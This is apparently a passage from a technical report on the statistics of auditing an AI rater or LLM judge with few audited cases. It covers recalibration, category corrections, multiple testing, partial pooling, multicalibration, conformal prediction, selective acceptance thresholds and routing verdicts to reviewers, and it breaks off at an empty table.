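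Real judges also show that accurate probabilities and good ranking of errors don't always go together. On HaluEval's original labels, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6's probabilities were less accurate than JEV's, but GPT-6 ranked its own errors about as well as JEV did, with an AUROC of 0.831 against 0.827.

Recalibration does affect a rule that accepts every verdict above a fixed score. For example, after scaling with the HaluEval temperature of 4.45, only JEV verdicts with an original confidence above 99.99% still score at least 90%. An overseer who recalibrates must choose a new threshold, or far more cases may go to review than intended.

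Some methods change the order of the scores. Isotonic regression gives equal scores to all the verdicts on one step, so it loses any useful differences between them. Histogram binning can reverse the order of two neighbouring bands if a small audit happens to find more errors in the more confident one. Van Calster and colleagues point out that with three or more possible outcomes, even the shift and stretch can change how well the scores separate cases.

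To rank verdicts better, the overseer must add information that the stated confidence doesn't contain, such as the topic of the question. That takes a larger model, and the improvement may be small. In the brain-injury data, refitting every weight on 822 patients raised the AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.85.

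## Correcting whole categories of cases

An audit can suggest a pattern that a single recalibration of the scores would miss, such as that the rater is often wrong on tax questions. The overseer might respond by lowering the confidence of every tax verdict, sending tax questions to a person, or reversing the rater's verdicts on them. Each of these would change how hundreds of outputs are treated, based on only a few audited cases.

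Suppose tax questions make up 5% of the rater's work, or 1,000 verdicts a month. A random audit of 100 of the rater's verdicts contains an average of five tax verdicts, and has a 12% chance of containing two or fewer.

Without a separate correction for tax questions, the overseer keeps the overall correction, which gives tax verdicts the same 90% as everything else. The s²/b² rule still applies, but b is now the gap between 90% and the rater's accuracy on tax questions. If that accuracy is 70%, the break-even number is 0.21/0.04, or just over 5 tax cases, which requires a random audit of about 105 cases. If it is 85%, the overseer needs 51 tax cases, which requires a random audit of about 1,020. An overseer who already suspects that the rater is less accurate on tax questions can avoid most of that work by sampling the 51 cases directly from the tax stratum.

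### Reversing, flagging and discounting

If the rater is wrong on a share p of its yes/no verdicts in a category, reversing them all leaves a share 1 − p wrong. Reversal therefore reduces errors only when p is above one half. With 30% errors, reversing the 1,000 tax verdicts would correct 300 and make the other 700 wrong.

A small audit can easily lead an overseer to reverse verdicts that are mostly correct. At a true error rate of 30%, five audited tax verdicts have a 16% chance of containing three or more errors. If the overseer then reversed every verdict in the category, the error rate would rise from 30% to 70%. Even five errors out of five barely passes a test at the 5% level, because a rater that is wrong half the time produces that result 3% of the time. When there are more than two possible answers, the overseer can't correct errors by reversing them, because knowing that an answer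 is wrong doesn't identify the right one.

Reversing a category's verdicts is more likely to reduce errors when the category separates passes from fails. Suppose the rater passes 800 tax answers, 160 of them wrongly, and fails 200, 140 of them wrongly. Reversing only the fails would reduce the errors from 300 to 220. But those 200 verdicts are 1% of the traffic, so a random audit of 100 cases contains one of them on average.

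Flagging a category for human review can be worthwhile at much lower error rates than reversing its verdicts. If an uncaught error costs $20 and a review costs $2, review saves money whenever more than 10% of the verdicts are wrong, assuming the reviewer catches the errors. A mistaken flag wastes reviewers' time, while a mistaken reversal turns right verdicts into wrong ones. Lowering the category's stated confidence, called discounting, can help at any error rate that differs from the stated one, given enough audited cases.

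### The danger of searching

Overseers often start without a suspect. They sort the audited cases by topic and look for the worst one. To see what this does, suppose the overseer audits 10 cases in each of 20 categories and the rater's error rate is 10% in all of them. (This calculation is original, like the others about the rater.) The chance that a given category shows three or more errors is

1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸) = 0.070,

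and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.930²⁰, or about 77%. The overseer will probably find a category that seems to have an error rate of 30% or more, although none exists. Lowering its confidence from 90% to 70% would then make an accurate figure 20 points too low.

One remedy is to name the categories before looking at the errors. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) recommends topic groups that matter for outside reasons, such as medicine for a system that predicts hallucinations. Naming the categories first also fixes their boundaries. Some software instead finds clusters of failures automatically and then looks for a name that fits them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns, citing earlier work, that a model that does badly on such a cluster often doesn't do badly on the whole category the name describes. The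 overseer should therefore write a membership rule that doesn't depend on whether a verdict was wrong, apply it to all the verdicts, and audit cases from the resulting category.

If the overseer must search across categories, they can require stronger evidence for each one. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of categories, so a 5% risk over 20 categories becomes 0.25% for each. Meeting that threshold takes five errors in ten audited cases, and most bad categories will have fewer than that in their sample.

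A milder standard limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) proposes it as a key measure of reliability for methods that look for patterns of failure in a model rather than single examples. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, ranks the categories from smallest to largest p-value, which here is the chance of seeing at least that many errors if the true rate were 10%. With 20 categories and a false discovery rate limit of 10%, the cutoff is 0.5% for the smallest p-value, 1% for the second, 1.5% for the third, and so on. The overseer reports every category down to the last one whose p-value is below its cutoff. If two categories had five errors each (a p-value of 0.16%) and a third had four (1.3%), the overseer would report all three with this method, but only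 the first two with Bonferroni.

The overseer can also search freely and then check each suspicion on fresh cases. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on searching for error patterns in language models, also recommends separating the step that proposes a pattern from the step that validates it. The table compares the options for 10 audited cases per category. In the last row, the overseer draws 30 new cases from every category that showed at least three errors.

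| Method | Errors required | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of catching a category with 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with no adjustment | 3 of 10 | 77% | 62% |
| One category named in advance | 4 of 10 | 1% | 35% |
| Search with Bonferroni | 5 of 10 | 3% | 15% |
| Search, then fresh cases | 3 of 10, then 7 of 30 | 4% | 52% |

Confirmation looks like the best trade-off. It has about the same false alarm rate as Bonferroni and catches more than three times as many bad categories. When no category is bad, it requires about 42 extra audits on average. The overseer should estimate the size of the correction from the fresh cases alone, because they picked the category for its high error rate in the first ten cases.

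### Partial pooling

Partial pooling, or empirical Bayes, applies shrinkage to many categories at once. It takes a weighted average of each category's own error rate and the overall rate:

estimate = A/(A + σ²) × category's rate + σ²/(A + σ²) × overall rate.

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the category's observed rate, and A is the variance of the true error rates across categories. The overseer estimates A by measuring how much the observed rates vary and subtracting the variation that chance would produce. If the result is negative, the overseer sets A to zero.

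Suppose 3 of the 10 audited tax verdicts are wrong. At an overall error rate of 10%, the sampling variance σ² is 0.09/10 = 0.009. If the observed rates of the 20 categories have a variance of 0.0126, then A, the variance of the true rates, is 0.0126 − 0.009 = 0.0036, so true rates typically differ from the average by 6 points. The observed tax rate gets a weight of 0.0036/0.0126, or 2/7, and the estimate is 10% + 2/7 × 20 points = 15.7%. The overseer would lower the confidence of tax verdicts to about 84%, instead of the 70% implied by the observed rate. With 30 errors in 100 tax cases, the weight would rise to 0.8 and the estimate to 26%.

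With A in place of b², the break-even number is 0.09/0.0036, so a category needs 25 audited cases before its own rate is a better guide than the overall one. With only 10 cases per category, an overseer would do worse correcting each category by its own rate than using the overall rate for all of them, because the typical error is 9.5 points for the category's own rate, 6.0 for the overall rate and 5.1 for the weighted average.

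The calculation can go wrong in two ways. First, as in a small pilot audit, a category with no errors in ten cases can appear to have no variance, and the formula would then use its 0% error rate unadjusted. Calculating σ² from the overall error rate avoids this. Second, 20 categories give a poor estimate of A. Its standard error in this example is about 0.004, which is larger than A itself. Wrongly estimating A as zero would be fairly safe, because the overseer would keep the overall correction.

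Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested partial pooling on four small language models. They repeatedly drew small samples from question-answering datasets, with as few as 10 questions in some topics, and compared each topic's estimated accuracy with the model's accuracy on the full dataset. They pulled each topic's average towards the prediction of a regression on features such as the topic's description and the model's confidence, rather than towards the overall average. On multiple-choice questions, the average squared error was about 30% lower than with each topic's own average and 20% lower than with the regression alone. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the usual ones, though some contained the true value only a little over 90% of the time.

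Partial pooling did less well on the text-generation tasks of the BIG-bench benchmark, where its squared error was 0.0016, against 0.0010 for the topic's own average. Most BIG-bench topics have many questions, so there was little noise to remove. The regression alone had a squared error of 0.0195, which shows how much harm a bad prediction can do when nothing limits its weight. Removing the topic descriptions from the regression made little difference, so pulling estimates towards a plain average may work nearly as well.

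Medical statisticians use the same idea when they estimate a drug's effect in 10 to 30 subgroups of a trial. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), regulators' guidance also proposes it, and in simulations it has produced much lower squared errors than standard subgroup estimates. However, the improvement is an average over groups. If the rater's true error rate on tax questions is 30%, ten audited cases will on average produce an estimate of 15.7%, and the tax verdicts will remain overconfident. The overseer should audit more cases in any category where errors would be especially harmful.

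### Groups that overlap

So far each case has belonged to one category, but a tax question can also be in German and have a long answer. Correcting each category separately can count the same errors twice. Suppose the rater is 20 points overconfident on German tax questions and well calibrated on everything else, half of the tax questions are in German, and half of the German questions are about tax. The rater is then 10 points overconfident on average in each category. If the overseer subtracts 10 points for tax and another 10 for German, the ratings become well calibrated on German tax questions but 10 points underconfident on all other tax questions and all other German questions.

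Multiaccuracy requires the errors to average out within every group on a list, including groups that overlap. If f(x) is the corrected confidence for case x, y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and c(x) is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, then

|average of c(x)(f(x) − y)| ≤ α for every group.

The average covers all cases, so the limit is loose for small groups. If α is 1 point, a group with 5% of the traffic could still be off by 20 points.

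In the German tax example, subtracting 6.7 points for each group satisfies the definition exactly. But confidence would still be 6.7 points too high on German tax questions, and it would be 6.7 points too low on the other tax and German questions. To fix this, the overseer has to list German tax questions as a separate group and find enough audited cases for it.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, a stricter condition that also requires confidence to match accuracy at each confidence level within each group. If half of the tax verdicts have 99% confidence and half have 79%, and both halves are right 89% of the time, the errors in confidence cancel across the group. The verdicts then satisfy multiaccuracy but not multicalibration.

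*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) presents a method that corrects overlapping groups without needing a list of them in advance. The method fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's errors from the features of audited cases, first across all cases and then separately among "yes" and "no" verdicts, because wrong "yes" verdicts and wrong "no" verdicts may have different causes. It adjusts the classifier's scores where the pattern of errors is strongest and repeats the search, ideally on fresh cases, until the strongest remaining pattern is smaller than α.

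The method was tested on a classifier that judged from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. The auditing model was given no information about race or sex. With 855 audited faces, the error rate on 415 other faces fell from 9.9% to 3.9%, and among dark-skinned women it fell from 39.8% to 12.5%. Reversing the classifier's verdict for every dark-skinned person it labelled as a man would have added errors, because by the published figures only about a quarter of those people were women. The method therefore had to find finer differences in the photographs.

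It also raised the error rate among men from 0.4% to 1.8%, or from about one misclassified man to four. On a second dataset, the rate fell from 23.1% to 11.3% among women and rose from 0.7% to 3.2% among men. Because four-fifths of the faces in that dataset were men, this added roughly four mistakes for every five removed. Kim and colleagues prove a "do no harm" guarantee, but it allows a group's error rate to triple and then rise a little further, a bound they describe as very pessimistic.

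### How many cases multicalibration needs

The theory shows how the required number of cases grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, but it leaves out constants, so it can't give a break-even number. Ordinary calibration needs on the order of 1/ε² cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that multicalibration needs on the order of 1/ε³ when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Halving the permitted error then takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for ordinary calibration.

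For a short, fixed list of groups, the number of audited cases needed returns to 1/ε², because the overseer can sort the cases by the combination of groups they belong to and estimate the accuracy for each combination. But k groups can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is 8 for three groups and 1,024 for ten, more than the number of cases in most audits.

The requirement also rises when software may define the groups itself, for example with any small decision tree. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, measures the richness of the possible groups by their VC dimension, d. The paper's algorithm, which avoids checking every group one by one, needs on the order of d/ε³ cases. Small groups raise the requirement further. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, note that the known bounds are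 inversely proportional to the share of cases in the smallest group. They left groups with less than 0.5% of the data out of their own experiments.

### Does it beat simple recalibration?

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, on nine datasets with 10 to 20 overlapping groups each. On tabular data such as census and loan records, ordinarily trained neural networks were already about as well calibrated in their worst group as multicalibration could make them. Multicalibration did improve badly calibrated models, but isotonic regression on the scores alone often improved them nearly as much.

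Multicalibration did better on text and images, reducing the worst group's calibration error in five of six tests. For one model that classified product reviews, the error fell from 0.094 to 0.047, compared with 0.078 for isotonic regression, though accuracy also fell by about two percentage points. For a model that detected toxic comments, isotonic regression had the lower error, 0.032 against 0.043. These results somewhat overstate how well multicalibration would work for an overseer with 200 audited cases, because Hansen and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one that did best on validation data, and 200 cases are too few for such a search.

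Part of Hansen and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to an overseer. They had fewer cases for training the model because they set some aside for multicalibration, but someone who audits another company's AI usually can't retrain it. The comparison with isotonic regression matters more.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion on that comparison. Its method, which Meta uses on hundreds of models, finds the groups itself with decision trees. On 11 datasets, it reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. In live tests at Meta, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models.

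The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Tax and colleagues divide each group's error by the amount that chance would produce, so the same miscalibration counts for more in a larger dataset, and seven of their datasets had more than 190,000 cases. On the smallest, with 11,079 cases, the improvement was only 2.8%. As a useful safeguard, though, MCGrad tests each round of corrections on held-out cases and leaves the scores alone if the first round makes them worse.

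MCGrad's default settings also show the scale Meta built it for. The sum of f(1 − f) over the cases in a group must be at least 20, where f is the predicted probability. If f is 90% for every case, a group needs about 220 cases, so MCGrad would need about 440 audited verdicts before it could divide the rater's work into two groups.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applied MCGrad to LLM judges that choose between two responses. Such a judge's calibration can vary with the length of the responses or with whether one comes from the judge's own model family. Averaged over the paper's datasets, MCGrad matched or beat every other recalibration method tested in both accuracy and log loss. Recalibration can improve accuracy in this setting only by moving a probability across 50%, which reverses the judge's choice. One of the comparisons formed groups only from clusters with at least 30 calibration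 cases. To reach that minimum for tax questions, the overseer would need to audit about 600 randomly chosen verdicts.

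## What conformal prediction guarantees with few audited cases

Conformal prediction limits how often its result will be wrong, whereas corrections and recalibration improve an AI's outputs on average but set no such limit. The method replaces the AI's single answer with a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the true answer in a chosen share of cases (the coverage), such as 90%. The guarantee holds even if the AI is inaccurate or badly calibrated, although a worse AI produces larger sets.

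### Split conformal prediction step by step

Suppose the rater also gives each answer a mark out of 100. The overseer asks human auditors to mark nine randomly chosen answers, which become the calibration set. The method is called "split" because the overseer keeps these cases apart from any used to build the AI or its error model.

1. Score each audited case by how far the AI was from the truth. Here the score is the difference between the rater's mark and the auditor's. From smallest to largest, the nine scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11 and 14.
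2. Multiply n + 1 by the target coverage, where n is the number of audited cases, and round up to get a position k. For 90% coverage, k = 10 × 0.9 = 9.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the cutoff. The ninth smallest is 14.
4. For each new answer, include every mark that is within the cutoff of the rater's. If the rater gives 70, the set runs from 56 to 84.

This works because, if nothing distinguishes a new answer from the nine audited ones, its unknown score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. It exceeds 14 only if it is the largest, which happens one time in ten.

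This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the ten cases is equally likely, so each case was equally likely to be the new one. If the overseer draws the audit at random from a month's verdicts, exchangeability holds for the rest of that month. It fails if the overseer audits only complaints or low-confidence verdicts, or applies last month's cutoff after the rater or the mix of questions has changed.

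With too few audited cases, k is larger than n. No audited score is then high enough to serve as the cutoff, so the set has to include every possible mark. With nine cases and a 95% target, k is 10, and the set for every answer runs from 0 to 100. A finite cutoff requires at least 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

### The overseer has only one calibration set

The 90% coverage is an average over the calibration sets the overseer might have drawn. If the nine audited answers happen to include no large disagreements, the cutoff is too low, and every prediction set built from it will be too narrow.

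*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes how much actual coverage varies from one calibration set to another. If the scores have no ties, the coverage from a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is m = k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)/(n + 2)). For a 90% target, this gives the following figures.

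| Audited cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 39% | 23% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 45% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 48% | almost zero |

The method aims for 90% coverage on average, so the actual coverage is about as likely to be below 90% as above it, however many cases the overseer audits. With a larger audit, any shortfall tends to be smaller. With 100 cases, the standard deviation of the coverage is 3 points, the same as for an audit of the rater's accuracy, because both estimate a 90% share from 100 cases.

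Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a stricter guarantee for small datasets. The overseer chooses a minimum coverage and how confident to be that a single calibration set will reach it, then uses the Beta distribution to find a cutoff high enough to meet both requirements. For at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, an overseer with 100 audited cases would take the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st.

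Taking the 96th smallest of 100 scores gives about 95% coverage on average, so the sets are larger than they need to be in most months. If the differences between the rater's marks and the auditors' follow the normal curve, the sets are about a fifth wider than under the usual method. With 1,000 cases, the overseer would take roughly the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st, which makes the sets only about 5% wider.

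The stricter guarantee also takes about three times as many cases to give any finite cutoff.

| Target coverage | Cases for a finite cutoff, usual guarantee | Cases for a finite cutoff, stricter guarantee (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

The numbers in the last column are the same as for an audit that finds no errors. This is because at the smallest sizes the cutoff is the largest audited score, so coverage falls below 90% only if none of the audited scores is in the worst tenth.

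An overseer who finds the sets too wide can accept a lower minimum coverage or a lower confidence. With 100 cases and the usual cutoff, for example, coverage falls below 86% about one time in ten. The overseer could therefore keep the narrower sets and report at least 86% coverage with 90% confidence. I think this is more honest than reporting 90% coverage without saying that it is an average over hypothetical audits.

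### From prediction sets to accepted verdicts

For a pass/fail verdict, the set can contain "pass", "fail" or both. A set with both always contains the correct verdict, so it counts towards coverage but gives the overseer no information. Suppose the overseer keeps the rater's 16,000 high-confidence verdicts and puts both verdicts in the set for the 4,000 low-confidence ones. The correct verdict is then missing only from the sets for the 800 high-confidence verdicts that are wrong. Coverage is 96%, but 5% of the single verdicts are wrong. If half of all the sets contained both verdicts, 90% coverage would allow one in five of the single verdicts to be wrong.

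An overseer who wants to accept verdicts without review therefore needs a limit on the error rate among the accepted ones. Selective classification provides this by accepting an output only if its confidence reaches a threshold. (Papers on the subject often call the share of cases accepted "coverage", which is different from conformal coverage.) *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops a similar procedure for LLM judges that choose the better of two answers.

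The overseer has to choose a maximum error rate and a confidence level in advance, for example at most 10% wrong with 90% confidence. The overseer then counts the audited cases at or above a threshold and the errors among them, and finds the highest true error rate that would produce that many errors or fewer at least 10% of the time. The threshold passes if this upper limit is at most 10%.

With no errors, the zero-error formula applies again. Since 0.9²² is 0.098, 22 accepted cases without an error are enough to support "at most 10% wrong" at 90% confidence. With one error, the overseer needs 38 accepted cases, and with two errors, 52.

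These are only the cases above the threshold, and a threshold often fails even when the true error rate is well under the limit. A random audit of 100 of the rater's verdicts includes about 80 from the high-confidence group, and the threshold passes only if at most four of those 80 are wrong. It has a 37% chance of failing, even though the group's true error rate is 5%, half the limit. In an audit of 250 cases, with 200 from the group, the chance of failing drops to about 8%.

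### Testing more than one threshold

Most overseers want the lowest threshold that passes, to accept as many verdicts as possible. But trying several thresholds risks a lucky result, just as searching across categories does. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this with the same Bonferroni correction. Jung and colleagues instead use fixed-sequence testing. They start with the strictest threshold, lower it in steps fixed beforehand, and stop at the first failure.

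Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for multiple tests, because the overseer can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test. The chance of that is at most 10%, however many thresholds follow.

In this invented example, an overseer has 100 audited cases and four thresholds. The table gives the upper limit on the error rate at each threshold, first at 90% confidence and then at the 97.5% that the Bonferroni correction requires for four tests.

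| Accepted cases | Errors | Upper limit, fixed-sequence | Upper limit, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| 70 | 3 | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| 90 | 8 | 14.0% | 16.8% |

With fixed-sequence testing, the first three thresholds pass and the fourth fails, so the overseer accepts about 70% of verdicts. No threshold passes with Bonferroni. But fixed-sequence testing starts at the strictest threshold, and if fewer than 22 audited cases clear it, it fails automatically and the search ends. The overseer can avoid this by using the stated confidence of all 20,000 verdicts to set the thresholds in advance, for instance at the most confident 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

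The correction requires many more cases when software searches every possible threshold. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested a judge that first marks a factual answer from memory and, if its confidence is too low, searches the web and marks the answer again. Each stage has its own threshold, so 1,000 calibration cases can produce up to a million pairs of thresholds. By the zero-error formula, a Bonferroni correction for a million pairs would require at least 160 accepted cases without an error to support a 10% error limit at 95% confidence, compared with 29 for a single pair.

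On the TriviaQA benchmark, with a 10% limit, the correction reduced the share of verdicts accepted from 63% to 1%. Badshah and colleagues point out that the correction is far too strict here, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. They used the uncorrected search for their main results, and the average error rate stayed at or below the limit in every configuration. But their formal guarantee doesn't cover that search, and an average below the limit is weaker than a 95% chance of being below it. An overseer who wants the guarantee could fix ten candidate thresholds for each stage in advance, which makes 100 pairs and reduces the minimum from 160 clean cases to 73.

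Fixed-sequence testing accepts the most cases when verdicts with higher confidence are more often right. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, plotted GPT-4's agreement with people against two measures of its confidence and found that agreement did not always rise with confidence. They treat a steady rise as an assumption behind the guarantee, though the argument above needs only a fixed order. A group of confident mistakes can still stop the search early. Their remedy is to train a separate model to rank the cases where the judge agrees with people above those where it doesn't.

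Stricter thresholds raise agreement less reliably when a judge has more answers to choose from. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement than a looser one. When Qwen2.5-72B chose the best summary, this happened for 14% of threshold pairs with five candidates and 34% with twenty. Random ordering would give about 50%.

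Li and colleagues use conformal prediction to make a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, then accept the judge's choice from the shortlist only if it leads the others by a large enough margin. The probabilities guaranteed at the two stages multiply, so allowing a 10% error rate at each stage guarantees only 81% agreement. The combined guarantee assumes that the shortlist is at least as reliable for accepted cases as for the rest, which they support with data but do not prove.

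### How well the guarantees hold for LLM judges

Jung and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test cases. They used a chain of three judges, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which each judge passes low-confidence cases to the next. A split counted as a success if agreement with people on the accepted test cases reached the target. The method guarantees success at least 90% of the time.

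| Dataset | Calibration cases | Target agreement | Share accepted | Success rate | Success rate without the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 500 | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot Arena (chat answers) | 500 | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J (mixed tasks) | 392 | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 56.5% |

The last column shows GPT-4 alone, using the lowest threshold at which its agreement on the calibration cases met the target. An overseer might naturally choose a threshold this way, but even with about 500 audited cases it missed the target roughly half the time. Trusting GPT-4's own confidence was worse. On Chatbot Arena, accepting every verdict with at least 85% confidence met the 85% target in only 0.1% of splits.

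The chain needs more audited cases than a single judge would. Jung and colleagues divide the permitted 10% risk among the three judges, which raises the minimum for a 90% target from 22 clean cases to 33 per judge. They also calibrate each later judge only on the cases the earlier ones passed on, so GPT-4's threshold depends on far fewer than 500 cases.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a looser rule that needs fewer cases. For a 10% limit, a threshold passes if the number of errors is at least one less than a tenth of the number of accepted cases. A threshold therefore needs 10 accepted cases if there are no errors, 20 if there is one and 30 if there are two, compared with 22, 38 and 52 under the binomial bound. But the rule is meant to keep the error rate below 10% only on average over calibration sets.

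Even that weaker guarantee doesn't hold in general, despite the paper's theorem. Suppose 15% of a judge's verdicts are wrong and its confidence is unrelated to its errors. A threshold can pass if the judge's ten most confident calibration verdicts are all correct, which happens about 20% of the time. But 15% of the accepted verdicts will be wrong whatever the threshold. The proof wrongly treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, even though the overseer chose the threshold using only the calibration cases.

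The measured results are better than this example might suggest, because real confidence scores carry some information. With a 10% limit and 50 to 1,000 calibration cases, the average error rate stayed at or below 10% for all four judges on three benchmarks. On the MT-Bench benchmark, Llama-3.1-70B accepted 36% of cases with 50 calibration cases, 50% with 200 and 55% with 1,000. Badshah and colleagues conclude that 200 cases provide most of the benefit. The average error at 50 cases is probably low partly because the judge accepted nothing in some splits and so made no mistakes in them.

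An average error rate just under 10% also means that many individual calibration sets give error rates above 10%. For a specialised judge on the same benchmark, the error rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, even with 1,000 calibration cases. Part of that variation is noise in the test sample, but an overseer who needs this month's error rate to be below 10% should use the binomial bound.

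None of these methods protects against a calibration set that is easier than the real work. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated on RewardBench and tested on two harder benchmarks, between 15% and 20% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, above the 10% limit. When they calibrated on the harder benchmarks and tested on RewardBench, only 3.5% to 6.7% were wrong, so the judges rejected many verdicts they could safely have accepted. Milder changes may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from others, and still met the target in more than 90% of splits.

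Mistakes by the human auditors can make the guarantee too strict or too lenient. In the *SCOPE* experiments, reversing a random 10% of the calibration labels cut the share of Chatbot Arena cases that Llama-3.1-70B accepted from 58% to 6%. The reversed labels made the judge look worse than it was, so the error rate among accepted cases fell too. But auditors who tend to agree with the AI make it look better than it is. If they miss a fifth of its mistakes and never reject a right verdict, a measured error rate of 10% means a true rate of 12.5%.

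### Guarantees within categories

A small category can have a very high error rate even when the overall error rate stays within its limit. If tax questions are 5% of the accepted verdicts, getting all of them wrong would add only 5 points to the overall rate. An overseer who wants a guarantee for tax questions has to calibrate on tax questions alone. A finite cutoff for 90% conformal coverage requires 9 tax cases, or about 180 randomly drawn verdicts. The stricter guarantee requires 29 tax cases, or about 580 verdicts. For selective classification, the 22 clean cases must all be accepted tax verdicts, so a random audit would need at least 440 cases.

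If an overseer has separate guarantees for 20 categories, each at 90% confidence, up to two can be expected to fail. To be 90% confident in all 20 together, the overseer can allow each guarantee a 0.5% risk of failing. Each category then needs at least 51 accepted cases without an error, or 1,020 in total.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues developed their stricter guarantee partly for this situation. In one of their examples, an aircraft designer needs separate limits on prediction error for different parts of the aircraft, some of which have very little data. Under the usual guarantee, coverage in those parts could be far below the target without anyone noticing.

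The size of the sets also becomes unpredictable. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, point out that researchers usually judge conformal methods by their average set size, although a user has only one calibration set. Sizes are even less predictable for methods that adapt the sets to each kind of case, because these methods rely on the few calibration cases nearby.

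Min and colleagues' method uses a related task with many labelled cases to learn how the scores depend on a case's features. It then adjusts this pattern to fit the few labelled and many unlabelled cases from the current task. An overseer could use last year's audits as the related task and this month's 19,900 unaudited verdicts as the unlabelled cases. They warn that merging data from different tasks can severely reduce coverage, so adding the old audits directly to the calibration set would be risky. Their method also makes coverage somewhat less certain, in exchange for steadier set sizes.

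### Valid guarantees that accept too little

A rule that accepts nothing satisfies any limit on the error rate. In the *SCOPE* experiments, with a 10% limit and 1,000 calibration cases, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 2.3% of cases on the difficult JudgeBench benchmark. It was right on 58% of all the cases, but its confidence did little to distinguish those from the cases it got wrong.

The running example has the same problem if the overseer sets too strict a limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the rater's confidence can separate only the two groups. The high-confidence group is wrong exactly 5% of the time. Because the test must pass a group that is no better than the limit at most one time in ten, this group would pass no more often than that, however many cases the overseer audits. If the rater always states 95%, there is only one group, which is wrong 10% of the time, so it would rarely pass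 even with a 10% limit.

More audited cases help when the AI's confidence is informative and the limit is well above the error rate of its most confident verdicts. On the HotpotQA benchmark in the web-search study, the share accepted under a 20% limit rose from 55% with 200 calibration cases to 70% with 500 and 77% with 1,500. Under a 10% limit, it rose only from 3% to 4% over the same range.

Better information made far more difference. Badshah and colleagues used the calibration cases to fine-tune the judge to predict its own mistakes, which raised the share accepted on HotpotQA at the 10% limit from 4% to 44%. At the 20% limit, letting the judge search the web raised it from 5% to 74%. An overseer who can accept very little under the guarantee should therefore look for a better confidence signal before auditing more cases.

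The guarantee's value also depends on how many reviews it saves. If the alternative is to review all 20,000 of the rater's monthly verdicts, a rule that accepts 2.3% of them saves 460 reviews a month. At that rate, the rule would take more than two months to save as many reviews as the 1,000 audits needed for a calibration set of that size, and the threshold would have to stay valid for that long. A rule that accepts half the verdicts would save 10,000 reviews in the first month.

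## Choosing which cases go to another reviewer

The verdicts that an overseer doesn't accept go to another reviewer, who may be a person or a stronger model. That reviewer makes mistakes too, so sending them verdicts makes the results more accurate only if they change more verdicts from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

### What routing gains and loses

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two shares that determine how much routing can achieve. The opportunity is the share of all cases where the reviewer is right and the AI is wrong. The risk is the share where the AI is right and the reviewer is wrong. When both are right or both are wrong, sending the case to the reviewer costs time but doesn't change accuracy. So

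accuracy with routing = AI's accuracy + share of cases sent where only the reviewer is right − share sent where only the AI is right.

Suppose a second reviewer corrects 70% of the rater's wrong verdicts but also overturns 10% of its right ones. Reviewing every verdict in the two confidence groups from earlier would have the following results.

| Group | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Change in right verdicts |
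|---|---|---|---|
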